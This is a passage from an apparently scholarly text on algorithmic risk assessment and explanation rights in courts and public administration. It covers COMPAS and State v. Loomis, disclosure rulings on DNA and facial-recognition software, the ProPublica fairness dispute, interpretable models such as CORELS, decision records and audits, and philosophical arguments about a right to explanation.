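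The Public Safety Assessment, which many American courts use when deciding on bail, is simple enough to score by hand. To estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date, it gives one point for a charge already pending at the time of the alleged offence, one for any earlier conviction, and one for missing court more than two years ago. Missing court once in the past two years adds two points, and missing it more than once adds four. A defendant with a pending charge, a conviction and one recent missed date has four points out of seven, which converts to level 4 on a six-level scale. The weights are public, so a defence lawyer can quickly check the score for mistakes.

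COMPAS, which the company Northpointe developed, is harder to check. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to produce three scores from one to ten, for reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. Each score is a rank, so an 8 means the person scored higher than roughly 70% of a comparison group, not that they have an 80% chance of reoffending. To turn the rank into a probability, a judge would need to know how often the police rearrested people with the same rank.

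Officials use risk scores at almost every stage after an arrest. Courts use them to decide who waits for trial in jail, whether a convicted person can stay in the community, and how closely probation officers should supervise that person. Prisons use them to assign security levels and treatment, and parole boards use them when considering early release. A tool's developers may have designed it for only one of these decisions.

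### State v. Loomis

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, alleged that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The court ordered a presentence report, which came with a COMPAS assessment. The assessment rated him high risk on all three scales. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone goes to prison.

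The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) quotes the trial judge, who ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". The judge imposed six years in prison and five years of supervision. Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing. At the hearing on that request, his expert testified that the court did not know how COMPAS compared people, or even whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California. The judge refused the request, saying he would have imposed the same sentence without the score.

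Loomis argued that using the score denied him due process in three ways. The first was that defendants have a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and he could not check the score's accuracy because Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could check the information used to produce the score. His report listed 21 questions with their answers, which recorded 12 previous arrests and four new charges or arrests while on probation. He had also seen everything the judge saw, and could argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong.

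He also argued that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence. An article published by the Ontario Bar Association explains that such scores describe the flock of geese and not any one goose. The Wisconsin court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but held that the score gives a judge who weighs it with other factors more information about the individual.

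Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took account of gender. He believed that it counted being male as a risk factor, whereas the state said that it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the scores more accurate and that Loomis had not shown that the sentencing judge relied on gender. He had not brought an equal protection claim, which might have been harder to answer.

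The court therefore upheld the sentence, but it limited how judges may use the scores. They may not use them to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any presentence report with a COMPAS score must warn the judge that:

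- the developer has kept the weights and the calculation secret
- the scores can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk person
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk
- it uses a national comparison group, nobody has validated it for Wisconsin, and it needs continual monitoring
- Northpointe designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing

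The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2017. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) had presented it as one in which the judge considered a risk score but did not base the sentence on it.

### What a warning cannot do

*Loomis* has many critics. *Algorithmic Injustice*, a law journal article, argues that the court failed to protect due process. The main weakness of the warnings is that judges can't act on them. A judge who reads that COMPAS may overstate the risk posed by minority offenders does not learn whether it did so for this defendant, or by how much. Some judges might ignore the score and others might mentally subtract a point, with no evidence to support either response.

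The warnings do not help the defendant either. Loomis could correct an incorrect arrest count, but nothing in his report would have revealed whether the software had misread a correct count or given it an absurd weight. Teachers in Houston had the same problem with their secret scores, and a federal judge thought the proper remedy might be to stop using the scores.

The limits on use are also hard to apply. Judges may consider the score when asking whether someone can live safely in the community, but not when deciding whether to send them to prison. For a defendant like Loomis, these are practically the same question. The appeal also depended heavily on the trial judge's later statement that the score had not changed the sentence, although he had listed it among his reasons at sentencing.

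Chief Justice Roggensack wrote separately to stress that judges may consider COMPAS but not rely on it. Justice Abrahamson, also writing separately, noted that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and got few answers, yet had refused to accept a brief from Northpointe. She would have required judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record.

### Seeing the answers and validating the tool

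A year later, *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017), in the Kansas Court of Appeals, dealt with a more basic kind of secrecy. Walls was due to receive probation for making a criminal threat. His score on a questionnaire called the LSI-R classed him as high risk, which allowed the judge to choose a stricter form of supervision. Walls objected that he had no record of violence and no drug or alcohol problem, but the judge let his lawyer see only a cover page with total scores for each broad topic.

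The appeals court vacated Walls's sentence. State law required the judge to share the presentence report, which included the questionnaire. Withholding the questionnaire also denied Walls due process, because the law made the stricter supervision depend on a score whose accuracy he could not challenge. He was entitled to see the questions, his answers and the points for each answer.

The courts in *Walls* and *Loomis* were closer than their results suggest. Loomis already had the questions and his answers. The Kansas court's order also gave Walls the points for his answers, which matter a great deal for the LSI-R because its total is a simple sum. Walls had not asked for proprietary material, so the court excluded it from the order and did not decide whether a defendant may see a secret formula.

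Canada's highest court instead asked for evidence that a tool works for the people officials use it on. Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man serving two life sentences, had spent more than 30 years in federal prisons. The prison service assessed him with five psychological and statistical tools that developers had tested mostly on non-Indigenous people. The results could affect his security level, parole hearings and escorted absences from prison, as Matychuk notes in *Eighteen Years of Inmate Litigation Culminates with Some Success*.

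In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), the Supreme Court of Canada relied on a statute requiring the prison service to take all reasonable steps to keep its information about prisoners accurate. Seven of the nine judges held that this duty covers test results as well as facts such as age and criminal record. The service had known for years about concerns that the tests were culturally biased, but kept using them without doing feasible research. The two dissenting judges held that the statute required the service only to record the scores correctly, even if the tests were unsound.

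The Wisconsin court had also faced a tool that nobody had validated locally, and it responded with a warning. The Canadian ruling instead makes the authority responsible for finding out whether the tool works. This is much better for prisoners, who cannot carry out validation studies themselves. Ewert still lost his constitutional claims, partly because he could not prove that the tools overestimated the risk posed by Indigenous prisoners, which the prison service had never investigated. He won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but he did not win a new risk assessment.

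### Software that produces evidence

Prosecutors also use software to connect suspects with crimes. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey Appellate Division case, police had recovered a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. The DNA on the revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the maker of TrueAllele, a program for interpreting small or mixed samples. TrueAllele linked Pickett to the revolver by calculating a likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the DNA data would be if he had contributed to the sample with how probable they would be if an unrelated person had.

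Pickett wanted his expert to read the source code before the court decided whether to admit this evidence. According to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*, other state courts had protected the code as a trade secret. The New Jersey judges ordered its disclosure on the condition that it stay confidential. They reasoned that trade secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing information, not to hide it from a defendant.

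The judges also set a test for future cases. A defendant must show a particular need for the code, and the judge considers the reasons for the request (including expert evidence), how specific it is, how the court can protect the company, and anything else relevant. The judges pointed to earlier reviews that had found serious errors in breathalyser software and in a DNA program New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions. They cited a rival program, STRmix, as another example, though its maker replied that some statements about it in the case were incorrect (STRmix, 2021).

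Pickett needed to know whether the program correctly implemented the mathematics its maker described. A feature attribution would have been of little use to him, because an explanation can accurately reflect how a program produced a result even if the program contains a bug.

The same court, the New Jersey Appellate Division, extended this reasoning to facial recognition in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023). After an armed robbery at a shop, a New Jersey police centre searched for the robber's face and found no match. It offered to try again with a better image, but detectives sent the footage to the New York police, whose analyst picked out a frame and named Arteaga as a "possible match". Two shop employees then chose his photograph from a set of six.

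Arteaga's lawyers asked for thirteen items, including the software's name, its error rates, its source code, any edits to the image, the other candidates and the analyst's training. Prosecutors supplied two, arguing that the search had only generated a lead and that they would rely on the witnesses at trial. The judges disagreed, because the search had determined which photographs the witnesses saw. If the software returns the wrong man, the robber's face is not among the photographs, and a witness can only choose an innocent person or nobody. The search's other candidates might include the real robber.

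Arteaga won the right to all thirteen items, but prosecutors said they could not provide the details, largely because the search had taken place in another state, according to the New Jersey Monitor's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024). By then he had spent nearly four years in jail awaiting trial, and he pleaded guilty so he could go home to his children.

In June 2026 the New Jersey Supreme Court narrowed the rule in *State v. Tybear Miles*. An informant had given police the Instagram account of a man seen near a murder, and police ran his profile picture through facial recognition. One search returned ten candidates, with Miles eighth. The court unanimously held that prosecutors must disclose which tools they used and how they used them, including the original image, any edits and the other candidates. But they need not hand over source code or other trade secrets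 unless the defendant shows a particular need, as in *Pickett*. Miles's lawyer had said he did not know whether the code would help.

EPIC's *New Jersey Court Rules State Must Disclose Facial Recognition Use* (2026) welcomed the ruling, while Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* stressed that it left out the source code. The compromise seems sensible. Even without the source code, a defendant with the candidate list can ask why police pursued the man in eighth place and not the seven above him, and the software's name and error rates may show whether an expert should look further. The ruling does not solve the problem that defeated Arteaga, because the court left trial judges to decide what happens if prosecutors fail to comply.

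### Screening airline passengers

The EU's Court of Justice has limited the kind of model police may use. In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged a law, based on an EU directive, under which airlines send booking data to the authorities. Computers compare the data with police databases and "pre-determined" criteria meant to identify unknown suspects.

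The Court's objection to self-learning systems, described earlier, rests partly on the word "pre-determined". Criteria are not pre-determined if a program can change them, or their weights, without human review. The Court was also concerned that passengers could not effectively challenge a match that nobody can explain. In 2018 and 2019, officials who reviewed the flagged passengers found that at least five out of six were false alarms.

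A passenger must be able to understand how the criteria and the program work well enough to decide whether to sue, though the Court did not require the authorities to publish the criteria. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at risk. These rights go considerably further than the Law Enforcement Directive's right of access. It remains unclear whether police could use a machine-learning model that stays fixed after training, since such a model does not change its own criteria but may be just as hard to understand as one that does.

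### The dispute about COMPAS and race

Two months before the *Loomis* ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica counted scores of five or more as predictions of reoffending and checked which defendants faced a new charge within two years.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
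| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Wrongly rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Wrongly rated low risk, among those who reoffended | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the third and fourth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely to have a high score as white defendants who did not reoffend. Northpointe replied by citing the last row. It argued that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups, so a judge could interpret it the same way whatever the defendant's race.

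Both were right about the numbers. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 why the two findings go together. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of its high scorers who reoffend, and FNR the share of its reoffenders whom the tool rates low risk. The share of non-reoffenders with a high score is then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool had the same positive predictive value (61%) and false negative rate (35%) for both groups. With reoffending rates of 51% and 39%, it would still wrongly give high scores to 43% of the non-reoffenders in one group and 27% in the other. Unless the tool is perfect or the reoffending rates are equal, somebody has to choose which kind of equality to give up. The reoffending rates are also open to question because they depend on policing. In 2019, Matias Barenstein found an error in ProPublica's data that made reoffending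 look more common than it was, though it had little effect on the third and fourth rows.

Explaining one person's score could not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe over whether COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. If a Black defendant with a score of 8 were correctly told that youth and earlier arrests had raised it, both organizations could accept that explanation. If, as Northpointe says, COMPAS does not use race, a counterfactual explanation would show that changing the defendant's race leaves the score unchanged. Finding the gap in error rates requires comparing thousands of scores with later outcomes.

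In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested whether COMPAS predicted reoffending better than ordinary people. They recruited 400 people online, who each read short descriptions of 50 Broward County defendants, with race omitted, and predicted who would reoffend. The majority prediction in groups of 20 was right 67% of the time, compared with 65% for COMPAS. The volunteers also wrongly predicted reoffending more often for Black defendants (37%) than for white ones (27%), so such a gap can arise without a secret algorithm. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did as well as COMPAS, as did a short rule list that other researchers developed.

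Official validation studies of COMPAS had mixed results. As the Wisconsin Supreme Court recounted, a 2007 review for California's prisons found no sound evidence that the tool predicted reoffending there. A 2010 study for the same department found it reliable and reported a value of 0.70 for its general scale, which means the scale ranks a randomly chosen reoffender above a randomly chosen non-reoffender 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The value for the violence scale was below 0.70.

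### Current uses and new laws

Some authorities now give scores more power than *Loomis* allowed. Under a Louisiana law passed in 2024, a prisoner can go before the parole board only if a tool called TIGER rates them low risk. In April 2025, Richard Webster reported for Verite News and ProPublica that TIGER had blocked a hearing for Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old, by rating him a moderate risk. The tool uses facts such as age at first arrest and does not account for prisoners' efforts to rehabilitate themselves. Alexander could receive a faithful explanation of his score and still have no way to improve it, because it depends on facts about his past that he cannot change.

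US federal prisons use PATTERN, a points system with a published scoring sheet, to help determine how much time prisoners can earn towards early release. Staff in England and Wales use the Offender Assessment System for sentencing advice, prison management and parole. The civil liberties group Statewatch reported in 2025 that staff used the system to profile more than 1,300 people a day.

Legislators have mostly responded by requiring a human to make the decision. A Virginia law in force since July 2025 requires this for bail, sentencing and parole. It lets defendants challenge an AI tool's recommendation on any ground the law already permits, but gives them no right to see how the tool works. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. It permits systems that support a human assessment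 based on objective facts linked to a crime. California has regulated a newer practice, using language models to draft police reports. Since January 2026 officers there have had to disclose the AI's role and keep the first draft, which a defence lawyer can compare with the final version.

### Consistency and the need for reasons

The best argument for risk scores is that judges do badly without them. The *Loomis* court worried about decisions left to intuition, and two people with the same record at least get the same score. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and colleagues used New York City bail records to simulate letting a model choose whom to detain. They estimated that the city could cut crime by defendants awaiting trial by up to 25% without jailing more people, or jail up to 42% fewer people without increasing crime. Dressel and Farid's volunteers may also have had an unfair advantage, because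 they learned after each answer whether they were right. Judges rarely get such feedback, and Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found in 2020 that statistical tools often outperformed people who didn't get it.

Judges decide for themselves whether to follow a model's recommendation. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues analysed a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomly determined whether a judge saw the Public Safety Assessment. Seeing it did not make the judge's bail decisions significantly more accurate. Letting judges override the score brings back some of the inconsistency it was supposed to remove, but if they never override it, they repeat its mistakes in every similar case.

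Even an accurate forecast cannot fully justify a sentence, because punishment is partly for what a person has already done. Someone wrongly rated high risk also has unusual difficulty proving the error. A benefits claimant can produce bank statements, but a man in prison cannot show that he would have committed no crime outside, and the authorities will never see their mistake either. He can only challenge the facts in his file, the tool's past accuracy for people like him, and the judge's reasons, so he needs access to all three.

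An invented judge might say:

> Your score puts you in a group in which about six in ten people were arrested again within two years. I cannot tell from the score whether you will be. I am ruling out probation because you committed new offences during two earlier periods of probation. This is in the court records, and you have not disputed it.

The defendant can contest each of these statements, and the grounds for the decision would still hold if the score turned out to be worthless. As with the benefits official, recording a view before seeing the score would help. If the trial judge in *Loomis* had written down a provisional sentence before opening the risk assessment, he would have had a record to support his claim that the score made no difference.

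## What can be done when no adequate explanation is available

The hypothetical judge could defend the sentence without the score. An authority whose decision does rest on a score it cannot faithfully explain has to make some other change, such as replacing the model, keeping better records, opening the system to outside checks, having an official decide afresh, or no longer using the system for that kind of decision.

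### A model that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argued that authorities should use interpretable models for serious decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. If an explanation matched a model in every case, it would be a readable model, and the authority could use it directly. If it matches the model in only 90% of cases, it is wrong about one person in ten, and nobody can tell from the explanation which people those are. This objection does not apply to changing one fact and rerunning the real model, because that involves no approximation.

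Rudin also disputed the belief that opaque models are more accurate. When the data consist of meaningful features such as age or previous convictions, different methods usually perform about equally well. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods' performance differed by at most 1% on the same data. The team gained much more from being able to read the results, which exposed faulty data and false assumptions.

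The best-known example comes from the Florida data at the centre of the COMPAS controversy. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, presented a program called CORELS, which produced this complete model of who will be arrested again within two years:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences, predict an arrest.
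3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three previous offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The list was right 66.5% of the time, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

(share of people misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. It can discard whole families of lists once it has proved that none could beat the best one found so far. It can therefore certify that no better list can be built from the conditions it was given, but only for the data it learned from and not for future defendants.

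A defendant can check this model without an expert. Suppose the court file lists three previous offences for a 22-year-old, but somebody else committed one of them. With the correct count of two, the second rule still applies and the prediction stays the same. If two of the three are mistakes, no rule applies and the prediction changes. The model also uses fewer entries, so an assessment is less likely to contain an error. Rudin calculated that if clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, more than half of COMPAS assessments contain an error, because each uses over 130 entries. With three entries, about 3% of assessments would contain one.

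People might be able to understand COMPAS if its owner published it. According to Rudin, experts designed it by hand, and its documentation suggests a fairly simple model. The owner can charge for COMPAS because it is secret, while a model that is only four lines long would be hard to license. Rudin suggested paying developers a lump sum for models that they then release to the public.

### Newer comparisons

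Later studies mostly support Rudin for data in tables. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020) compared models on criminal records from Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as opaque ones, and better than COMPAS or the Public Safety Assessment.

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025) used German administrative records on 274,515 jobseekers to predict how long each would stay unemployed. The researchers compared CatBoost, which combines many decision trees, with a single tree that uses at most four questions per person and fits on one sheet of paper. CatBoost explained only 15% of the variation in unemployment. The small tree did worse by 5%, apparently meaning five percentage points, which would be a third of CatBoost's figure. Yet the share of the longest-unemployed people that the employment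 office would have identified fell by only 1–8%, depending on how many people it could screen. The office could make up the difference by screening more people.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) compares two models on data from a health survey. An explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, scored 0.843, and a recent neural network built for tables scored 0.844. The readable model took 0.1 seconds to make predictions for 88,413 people, while the network took 19 minutes.

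An opaque model is sometimes more accurate than an interpretable one. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model ranked a randomly chosen positive case above a negative one 91.7% of the time, compared with 90.0% for an interpretable model. Predictors built from post-hoc explanations lost little of that accuracy, and the researchers concluded that an opaque model with explanations can work well. Their result concerns average performance, so it does not show that the explanation sent to a particular person is right. They also discovered that the obvious way to read LIME's output in their software reversed the direction of every explanation. They caught the mistake, but it illustrates Rudin's warning that an office that uses a model and a separate explanation method must debug both.

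*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets. For yes-or-no predictions, it found no stable ranking of the methods and no reliable way to tell in advance which would suit a dataset. To choose an interpretable method, the benefits office would therefore have to try several on its own files.

### What readability cannot fix

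Interpretable models work poorly with free text, images and very large numbers of features. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) gives this as the reason governments widely use opaque models even though they are hard to supervise. An office that wants software to read interview transcripts may find no interpretable model that can do so.

A model can also be too long to follow even if each line is readable. In a rule list, each "otherwise" means that no earlier rule applied, so a person whose case was decided by rule 40 has to check that none of the first 39 applied. A decision tree avoids some of this work, because each person needs to follow only one branch.

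More importantly, a model can be clear and still have no justification. The Florida rule list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no previous offences will be arrested again, but that a 19-year-old woman with the same record will not. Anyone can see that the model uses sex, which makes it easier to challenge but no more lawful. Angelino and colleagues warned that such lists are unsuitable for making policy because they do not describe causes or account for the consequences of mistakes. The two-feature benefits formula is just as readable, but the office still could not say why a late report and a house move were reasonable grounds for doubting someone's income.

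Amsterdam built an explainable boosting machine with 15 features to choose which welfare applications to investigate. According to a 2025 investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, the city corrected the model after tests showed bias against some groups. Other biases appeared in a live trial in 2023, and the city abandoned the project.

### Records of the whole process

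If the authority keeps an opaque model, it can at least open the rest of the decision to review. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* divides the process into four stages and twelve steps. Commissioning covers procurement, defining the problem and assessing the impact. Model building covers collecting and preparing data, training and testing. Decision-making covers deployment, use and consequences, and investigation covers audit and disclosure.

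At each step, the people responsible ask who might later demand an account from them, and keep the records that person would need. A judge reviewing the claimant's suspension could learn a good deal from these records without understanding the model. The contract might show that the supplier sold the model for choosing cases to investigate, not for stopping payments. The training records would show that it was trained only on data about claimants whom staff had already decided to investigate. The usage log would show whether an official opened the file.

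Cobbe, Lee and Singh insist on recording what actually happened, because daily practice often departs from the manual. They also advise against keeping everything, because important entries can be hard to find in a mass of undifferentiated logs, which also creates a new store of sensitive information about claimants. Their framework helps an authority decide what to record but does not prescribe a format.

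Brandes counts the record of an individual decision as sufficient if it is true and if an outsider, using nothing beyond that record and the material it refers to, could say why the decision came out as it did, see its limits, work it out again and challenge it. Brandes derives ten questions from these four uses. The table gives the answers for the suspension in the model letter.

| Question | Entry in the claimant's record |
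|---|---|
| What did someone assert? | The model estimated a 65% chance of undeclared income |
| Why was the matter unsettled? | The office had no evidence about the claimant's actual income |
| What material did the office use? | Report received 9 October; move on 21 September |
| Who or what decided? | The program, with no official involved |
| Which rule applied, and how? | Suspend at 50%; section 14 requires reasonable grounds for doubt |
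| What was the result? | Payments suspended from 3 November for up to 28 days |
| What does the result not establish? | That the claimant has undeclared income or committed fraud |
| What must remain true? | Both recorded dates are correct |
| Can someone repeat the decision? | Yes, using the stored file and model version |
| How can someone challenge it? | Send evidence by 1 December, or appeal to the tribunal |

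A tribunal could rerun the model without the late report, get 0.20 and see that the case depends on one date. It could also see that the estimate was the office's only ground, and decide as a matter of law whether that was enough. The seventh answer protects the claimant from other officials. Without it, a housing department that saw the word "suspended" might assume fraud.

The office should make the record when it suspends the payments, because a reader cannot distinguish an accurate account written months later from a rationalisation. One of Brandes's automatic checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision. But the office itself enters the time, so the check cannot prove that the time is correct.

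More generally, automatic checks can miss false statements in a record. Brandes introduced 164 separate faults into three invented records. Ordinary format validation caught the 51 faults that removed a required section but missed the other 113, and it accepted a record in which every answer was blank. Brandes had designed additional checks to catch the remaining faults, and they did. None of the checks caught a record that falsely described a disputed decision as unanimous.

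To expose a false record, a reviewer needs evidence that the decision-maker did not write, such as the claimant's own receipt for the income report. A bad decision is much easier to detect when the record is true. If the office's rule required a score of 0.70 and the record gave 0.65, any reader could find the mistake. Brandes tested the proposal on decisions about objects, such as whether a company may publish an image, and does not claim that it satisfies any legal duty to give reasons.

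### Audits, registers and impact assessments

An authority can also have the system checked as a whole. An impact assessment examines its likely effects before use, a public register lets outsiders know that it exists, and an audit tests whether it works as intended. EU data protection law already requires an impact assessment for much automated profiling that has significant effects.

Authorities and companies often fail to publish these documents. In 2024, the UK government required its departments to enter their algorithmic tools in a public register. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that the register held only 33 entries in January 2025. New York City requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish yearly bias audits. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and reported in 2024 that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice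 to applicants. The others had not necessarily broken the law, because employers decide whether the law covers their tools, and outsiders cannot check.

Publication does not guarantee useful content either. The EU's public database of online content restrictions listed more than 4.7 billion statements in November 2026. Brandes examined one whose compulsory field for the facts relied on contained only "VIDE", French for "empty". Brandes also cites a survey of 100 practitioners on how record-keeping had changed their organisations. Most of those who noticed a change considered it positive, but some described colleagues falsifying records. In one account, staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

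Outside scrutiny sometimes changes what an authority does. In 2021, after outside reviewers criticised it, Rotterdam suspended a model that ranked welfare recipients for investigation. There is much less evidence on whether audits lead authorities to reverse decisions about individuals.

An audit could help the benefits claimant if it found a serious error, for example that only 45% of claimants with both facts have undeclared income. The office should then restore payments to everyone in that group. But if the audit confirmed the 65% figure, it would not show whether this claimant was among the 35% who have no undeclared income, so the office could not give the audit certificate as a reason for the suspension.

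### A fresh decision by an official

An official can decide the case again without the score. Data protection law in the EU and the UK gives many people subject to solely automated decisions a right to human intervention. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* notes that in English law, an official whom legislation names as the decision-maker may take advice but may not hand over the decision entirely.

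To make the second decision independent, the office should remove the score, the model's explanation and the suspension letter from the file, then give it to someone who took no part in the first decision. That official reads the bank statements, asks the claimant about anything unclear, and records the findings. The experiments on human oversight described earlier give good reason to hide the score, since they found that people often follow wrong advice.

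Hiding the score is not quite enough, because if the model flagged every file the official receives, the official knows that each claimant scored high. The office could mix in files that the model did not flag. Suppose 65% of flagged claimants and 15% of the others have undeclared income. If the office mixed the two groups equally, the official would know only that 40% of the claimants overall have undeclared income, and would have to look at the evidence to tell them apart.

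The official may still be prejudiced, or wrong, as staff in Michigan often were. But the official can name the wages or the missing invoice that led to the decision, and the claimant can dispute it. This takes time, so the office should resume payments during the review unless it already has other evidence against the claimant.

A claimant who receives a new decision may already have gone weeks without money, and would probably still have a right under Article 15 of the GDPR to know how the model used their data in the first one. An office that reviewed only the cases in which people complained would leave the same error in the other cases.

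### Not using the system for that decision

Some uses of a model cannot be made acceptable. If the office cannot truthfully explain the score and has no other evidence, it should not stop anyone's payments because of that score. The French rule on self-revising algorithms and the Houston agreement on teachers' scores already set similar limits.

Rudin proposed that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should be allowed to deploy an opaque model if an interpretable one performs equally well. A weaker rule would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. The stronger rule would need a definition of equal performance, because a supplier could argue that 91.7% accuracy is better than 90.0%. The weaker rule would at least force the supplier to try the alternatives, and the authority could then decide whether the difference in accuracy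 was worth leaving a decision unexplained.

If the benefits office drops the model, its officials will have to read more files to find the same number of people with undeclared income. Among the claimants the office has investigated, the average estimated chance of undeclared income is 32%. If the estimates are accurate, officials who chose such claimants at random would have to read about 203 files to find 65 people with undeclared income. With the model, they would need to read only 100 files from claimants with both facts.

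The office can keep most of this advantage if it uses the score only to choose which files officials read first and continues payments in the meantime. Such selection can still discriminate, as the Dutch court feared about SyRI, so the office would need to audit it. The office could also hire more investigators. In the German jobseeker study, screening a larger share of people often found more of those at risk than a comparable improvement in prediction did.

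### Whether anyone has a right to an individual explanation

These options raise the question of what an individual explanation is for. Jongepier and Keymolen observe in *Explanation and agency* that researchers have paid far more attention to how to explain algorithms than to why people should have a right to an explanation.

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh gives the most influential answer in *The right to explanation* (2022). Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to something if it protects an important and widely shared interest from a real threat, nothing else would protect that interest as well, and the burden it imposes is tolerable. For explanations, the interest is "informed self-advocacy", which means being able to represent one's interests to those who make the rules, plan one's life around those rules, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. The last two abilities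 correspond closely to recourse and contestability.

This interest is strongest in institutions that have power over people who cannot realistically leave. *The Right to Explanation* begins with Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who cannot obey rules he does not know or answer a charge nobody will state. A benefits claimant is in a similar but milder position. Vredenburgh argues for a right to an account of the rules and of what generally causes outcomes under them, with free experts to help people understand it. This does not require the office to describe every calculation inside its model.

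Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation*, argues that automated systems can hardly provide what people's reasons for wanting explanations require. In a passage quoted on the blog downes.ca, Taylor argues that someone who asks for reasons treats the source of a decision as a rational being, and that a model is no more rational than a tree that drops a branch on a car. Taylor recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes instead.

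Taylor is right that a model has no reasons of its own, but the claimant is asking the benefits office. Its staff chose the threshold and made suspension the consequence of reaching it, so they can be expected to have reasons. Judging outcomes is necessary for finding problems such as unequal error rates, which no single explanation reveals, but it cannot show the claimant that a clerk entered the wrong date.

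Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, accept that explanations are sometimes valuable but argue that a general right to them is often unnecessary, unfeasible or badly targeted. Huang and Grote place them among critics who say such a right would demand more transparency than people expect from public policy, or even from good science. John Zerilli and colleagues warned of this double standard in 2019. They preferred the kind of explanation people give each other, in terms of aims and the considerations that mattered, to a complete account of a model's inner workings, since no official could give an equivalent account of their own decisions.

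Officials cannot explain how their brains reach a decision, which is a strong reason not to demand the mathematics of a model from their office. But this comparison does little to justify giving the claimant no reasons, because the law often requires officials to give them too. Vredenburgh avoids holding computers and people to different standards by applying the right to explanation to any opaque bureaucracy, whether or not it uses computers.

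Huang and Grote report a more practical problem raised by Thomas Grote and Norbert Paulo, who argue that people need both statistical training and knowledge of the subject to interpret an algorithmic explanation correctly, and that most people have neither. Huang and Grote draw on this work when they compare public assurance about a model's reliability with public trust in science. The free experts Vredenburgh describes would partly solve the problem. A simpler letter would also partly solve it, because people don't need statistics to recognize that an income report arrived on time.

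According to Huang and Grote, Dishaw thinks the right needs a more fundamental basis than informed self-advocacy. Dishaw also holds that to justify an algorithmic decision, an authority must convey the reasons for that particular decision. Evidence that the model works well for most people would not be enough. This view fits the law on benefits better than the comparison with science does. A patient may reasonably trust a drug because it passed a trial, but an office that takes away someone's income must show that the conditions for doing so apply to that person.

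### Which options can supply reasons

The legal checklist set out earlier shows how much each option would add to the claimant's letter.

| Option | What it can add | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretable model | A faithful account of how the data produced the score | Evidence about income, and why the score meets the legal test |
| Process and decision records | Who did what, when, with which data and under which rule | Any ground the office did not have when it decided |
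| Audit, register or impact assessment | Evidence of how reliable the system is | Almost everything about this claimant |
| Fresh decision by an official | New findings and legal grounds | An explanation of the original suspension |
| Not using the system | No score left to explain | Reasons for whatever the office decides instead |

An interpretable model and good records supplement reasons by making part of the decision letter accurate and easier to check. An audit also supplements reasons if the office sends its findings about the claimant as well. If the office sends only the audit, the claimant gets an assurance instead of reasons and has nothing specific to dispute.

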